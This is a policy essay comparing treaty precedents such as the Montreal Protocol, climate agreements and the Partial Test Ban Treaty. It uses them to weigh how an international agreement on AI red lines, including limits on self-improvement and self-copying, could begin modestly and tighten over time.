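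### How the ozone treaties grew stricter

The ozone treaties are the most encouraging precedent for starting small. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and share information but did not require anyone to cut CFC production. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a year before the convention took effect.

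The limits on CFCs then tightened quickly.

| Year | Agreement | Limit on CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | None |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Half of 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | London revisions | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen revisions | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Later amendments to the Montreal Protocol covered more chemicals. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 set limits on hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Every UN member state eventually joined the protocol.

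Negotiators had prepared for this in the original text. Members had to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. If they failed to reach consensus, a large majority could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision bound everyone without new ratification. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so.

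A treaty on red lines could include all of these provisions. The technical body that Segerie wants would conduct the scientific reviews, and members could vote to lower a threshold. Trade restrictions might be even more effective for AI than for CFCs, since advanced chips come from a handful of factories. A country that refused to join could lose access to those chips.

But only some red lines can be tightened in this way. The ozone negotiators had a quantity they could reduce from one meeting to the next. A threshold for self-improvement is similar, because members could lower the permitted pace from five times to two. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is complete when it takes effect, and no later meeting could turn it into a limit on AI research. If governments begin with limits on use, they will have to negotiate limits on development separately.

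Phasing out CFCs was also easier economically. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, and the American company DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Campaigners against superintelligence offer controllable, specialised AI as the substitute, but the leading companies and many of their investors expect much larger profits from general systems.

The same legal design has worked less well for climate change. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, followed by the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. The United States never ratified Kyoto, each country chooses its own target under Paris, and global carbon dioxide emissions are well above their 1992 level. A framework lets governments tighten an agreement later, but they still have to want to, and AI resembles fossil fuels more than CFCs in how much money and power depend on it.

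### How many states join and how much they change

Political scientists have studied whether a treaty should begin with many states and weak rules or with few states and strong ones. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of a treaty as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. They argued that governments often keep their promises because they promised very little.

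By that definition, a ban on AI control of nuclear launches may have almost no depth. The United States and China have already said that humans should make launch decisions, so perfect compliance would be little evidence that they would accept a harder limit. The ban could still be valuable if a future government were tempted to abandon that position. A strict red line on AI self-improvement would have great depth, since it would change what the leading companies do every day.

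The same three scholars compared ways of building a treaty in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, a group that begins with the most committed states and admits others gradually ends up with deeper cooperation than one that admits every state at the start. The early members set a demanding standard, and reluctant states have fewer chances to weaken it. This is a reason to prefer the willing coalition that the organisers also proposed to a search for the lowest common denominator among all governments.

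This model is harder to apply to AI, however, because the states that host most of the leading companies are among the most reluctant. The leaders of 21 countries who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 could write a strong treaty, but it would directly govern only a small part of the industry. They would need some other means of influence, such as control over access to their markets, to affect companies in the United States and China.

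Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) offers a partial solution to the trade-off between wide membership and strong commitments. In his model, the trade-off arises when every member must follow the same rule. If a treaty sets different duties for different states, reluctant states can join without weakening what the others have promised. The ozone negotiators used this approach when they gave developing countries more time to comply.

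A treaty on AI could likewise vary some duties by country. Countries with large data centres could accept inspections, while countries without them could promise to report incidents and refuse to host forbidden projects. But the prohibition on uncontrolled self-copying would have to be equally strict everywhere, because a system that spreads across the internet can start in the most permissive country. For red lines on loss of control, governments therefore cannot entirely avoid choosing between wide membership and strong rules.

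### Do demands for a ban help?

People who want a ban may also affect whether red lines are adopted. Sociologists call the influence of radicals on moderates' success a radical flank effect. Radicals may make a moderate proposal look reasonable, or they may discredit everyone who shares their cause.

In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines examined the income of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Outside donations to moderate groups rose considerably as others became more radical, which suggests that fear of the more radical groups led donors to favour the moderates. Much else changed in American politics in those years, so the figures do not isolate the cause.

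*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments in which participants were given descriptions of animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. This is evidence against the idea that the demand for a ban will help red lines by itself, since most campaigners against superintelligence lobby, publish and hold lawful protests.

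Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019), in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, traced the American climate debate after campaigners began asking universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The campaign gained limited ground, but previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention and became more respectable. If the AI debate works the same way, bills to ban superintelligence could make officials more comfortable discussing a red line on AI self-improvement.

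These studies cover donors, the public and the press, but a treaty depends on negotiations between governments, whose ministers weigh security and growth. The two AI campaigns are also less distinct from each other than most moderate and radical campaigns, because some of the best-known people signed both texts. An opponent who thinks Hinton's support for a ban is extreme may also distrust the red lines he supports. The research gives the organisers no strong reason to welcome or fear the campaigns for a ban.

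### When a small agreement gets in the way

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how a modest agreement can weaken the case for a larger one. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and public alarm pushed governments to act. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed banning all tests but could not agree on inspections, so they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

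The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which benefited public health but also removed the harm that had alarmed people. The two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A comprehensive ban opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not entered into force. In 1991 a group of non-nuclear states tried to extend the treaty to underground tests, but each of the three original parties could veto an amendment, and the United States and Britain opposed this one.

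Perhaps no broader ban was possible in 1963, in which case the partial treaty replaced nothing. Even so, its design made the next step harder than the one after Montreal. An agreement on AI would be most likely to block stronger limits if:

- it dealt with the harms that frighten the public and left the research behind them alone;
- any leading AI power could veto a change to it;
- it accepted a company's own approval as proof of control;
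- it prevented individual countries from passing stricter laws.

A treaty limited to nuclear launches and autonomous weapons would have the first of these faults, because politicians could present it as the answer to dangerous AI while companies continued to automate their research. If talks proceeded by consensus, as Russia demanded in September 2026, the treaty would have the second fault as well.

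The organisers' three pillars for a treaty include an independent body to check compliance, which would guard against the third fault. The pillars do not include a date for reviewing the limits or a rule for tightening them by vote, so negotiators who want red lines to lead to broader limits would have to add both.
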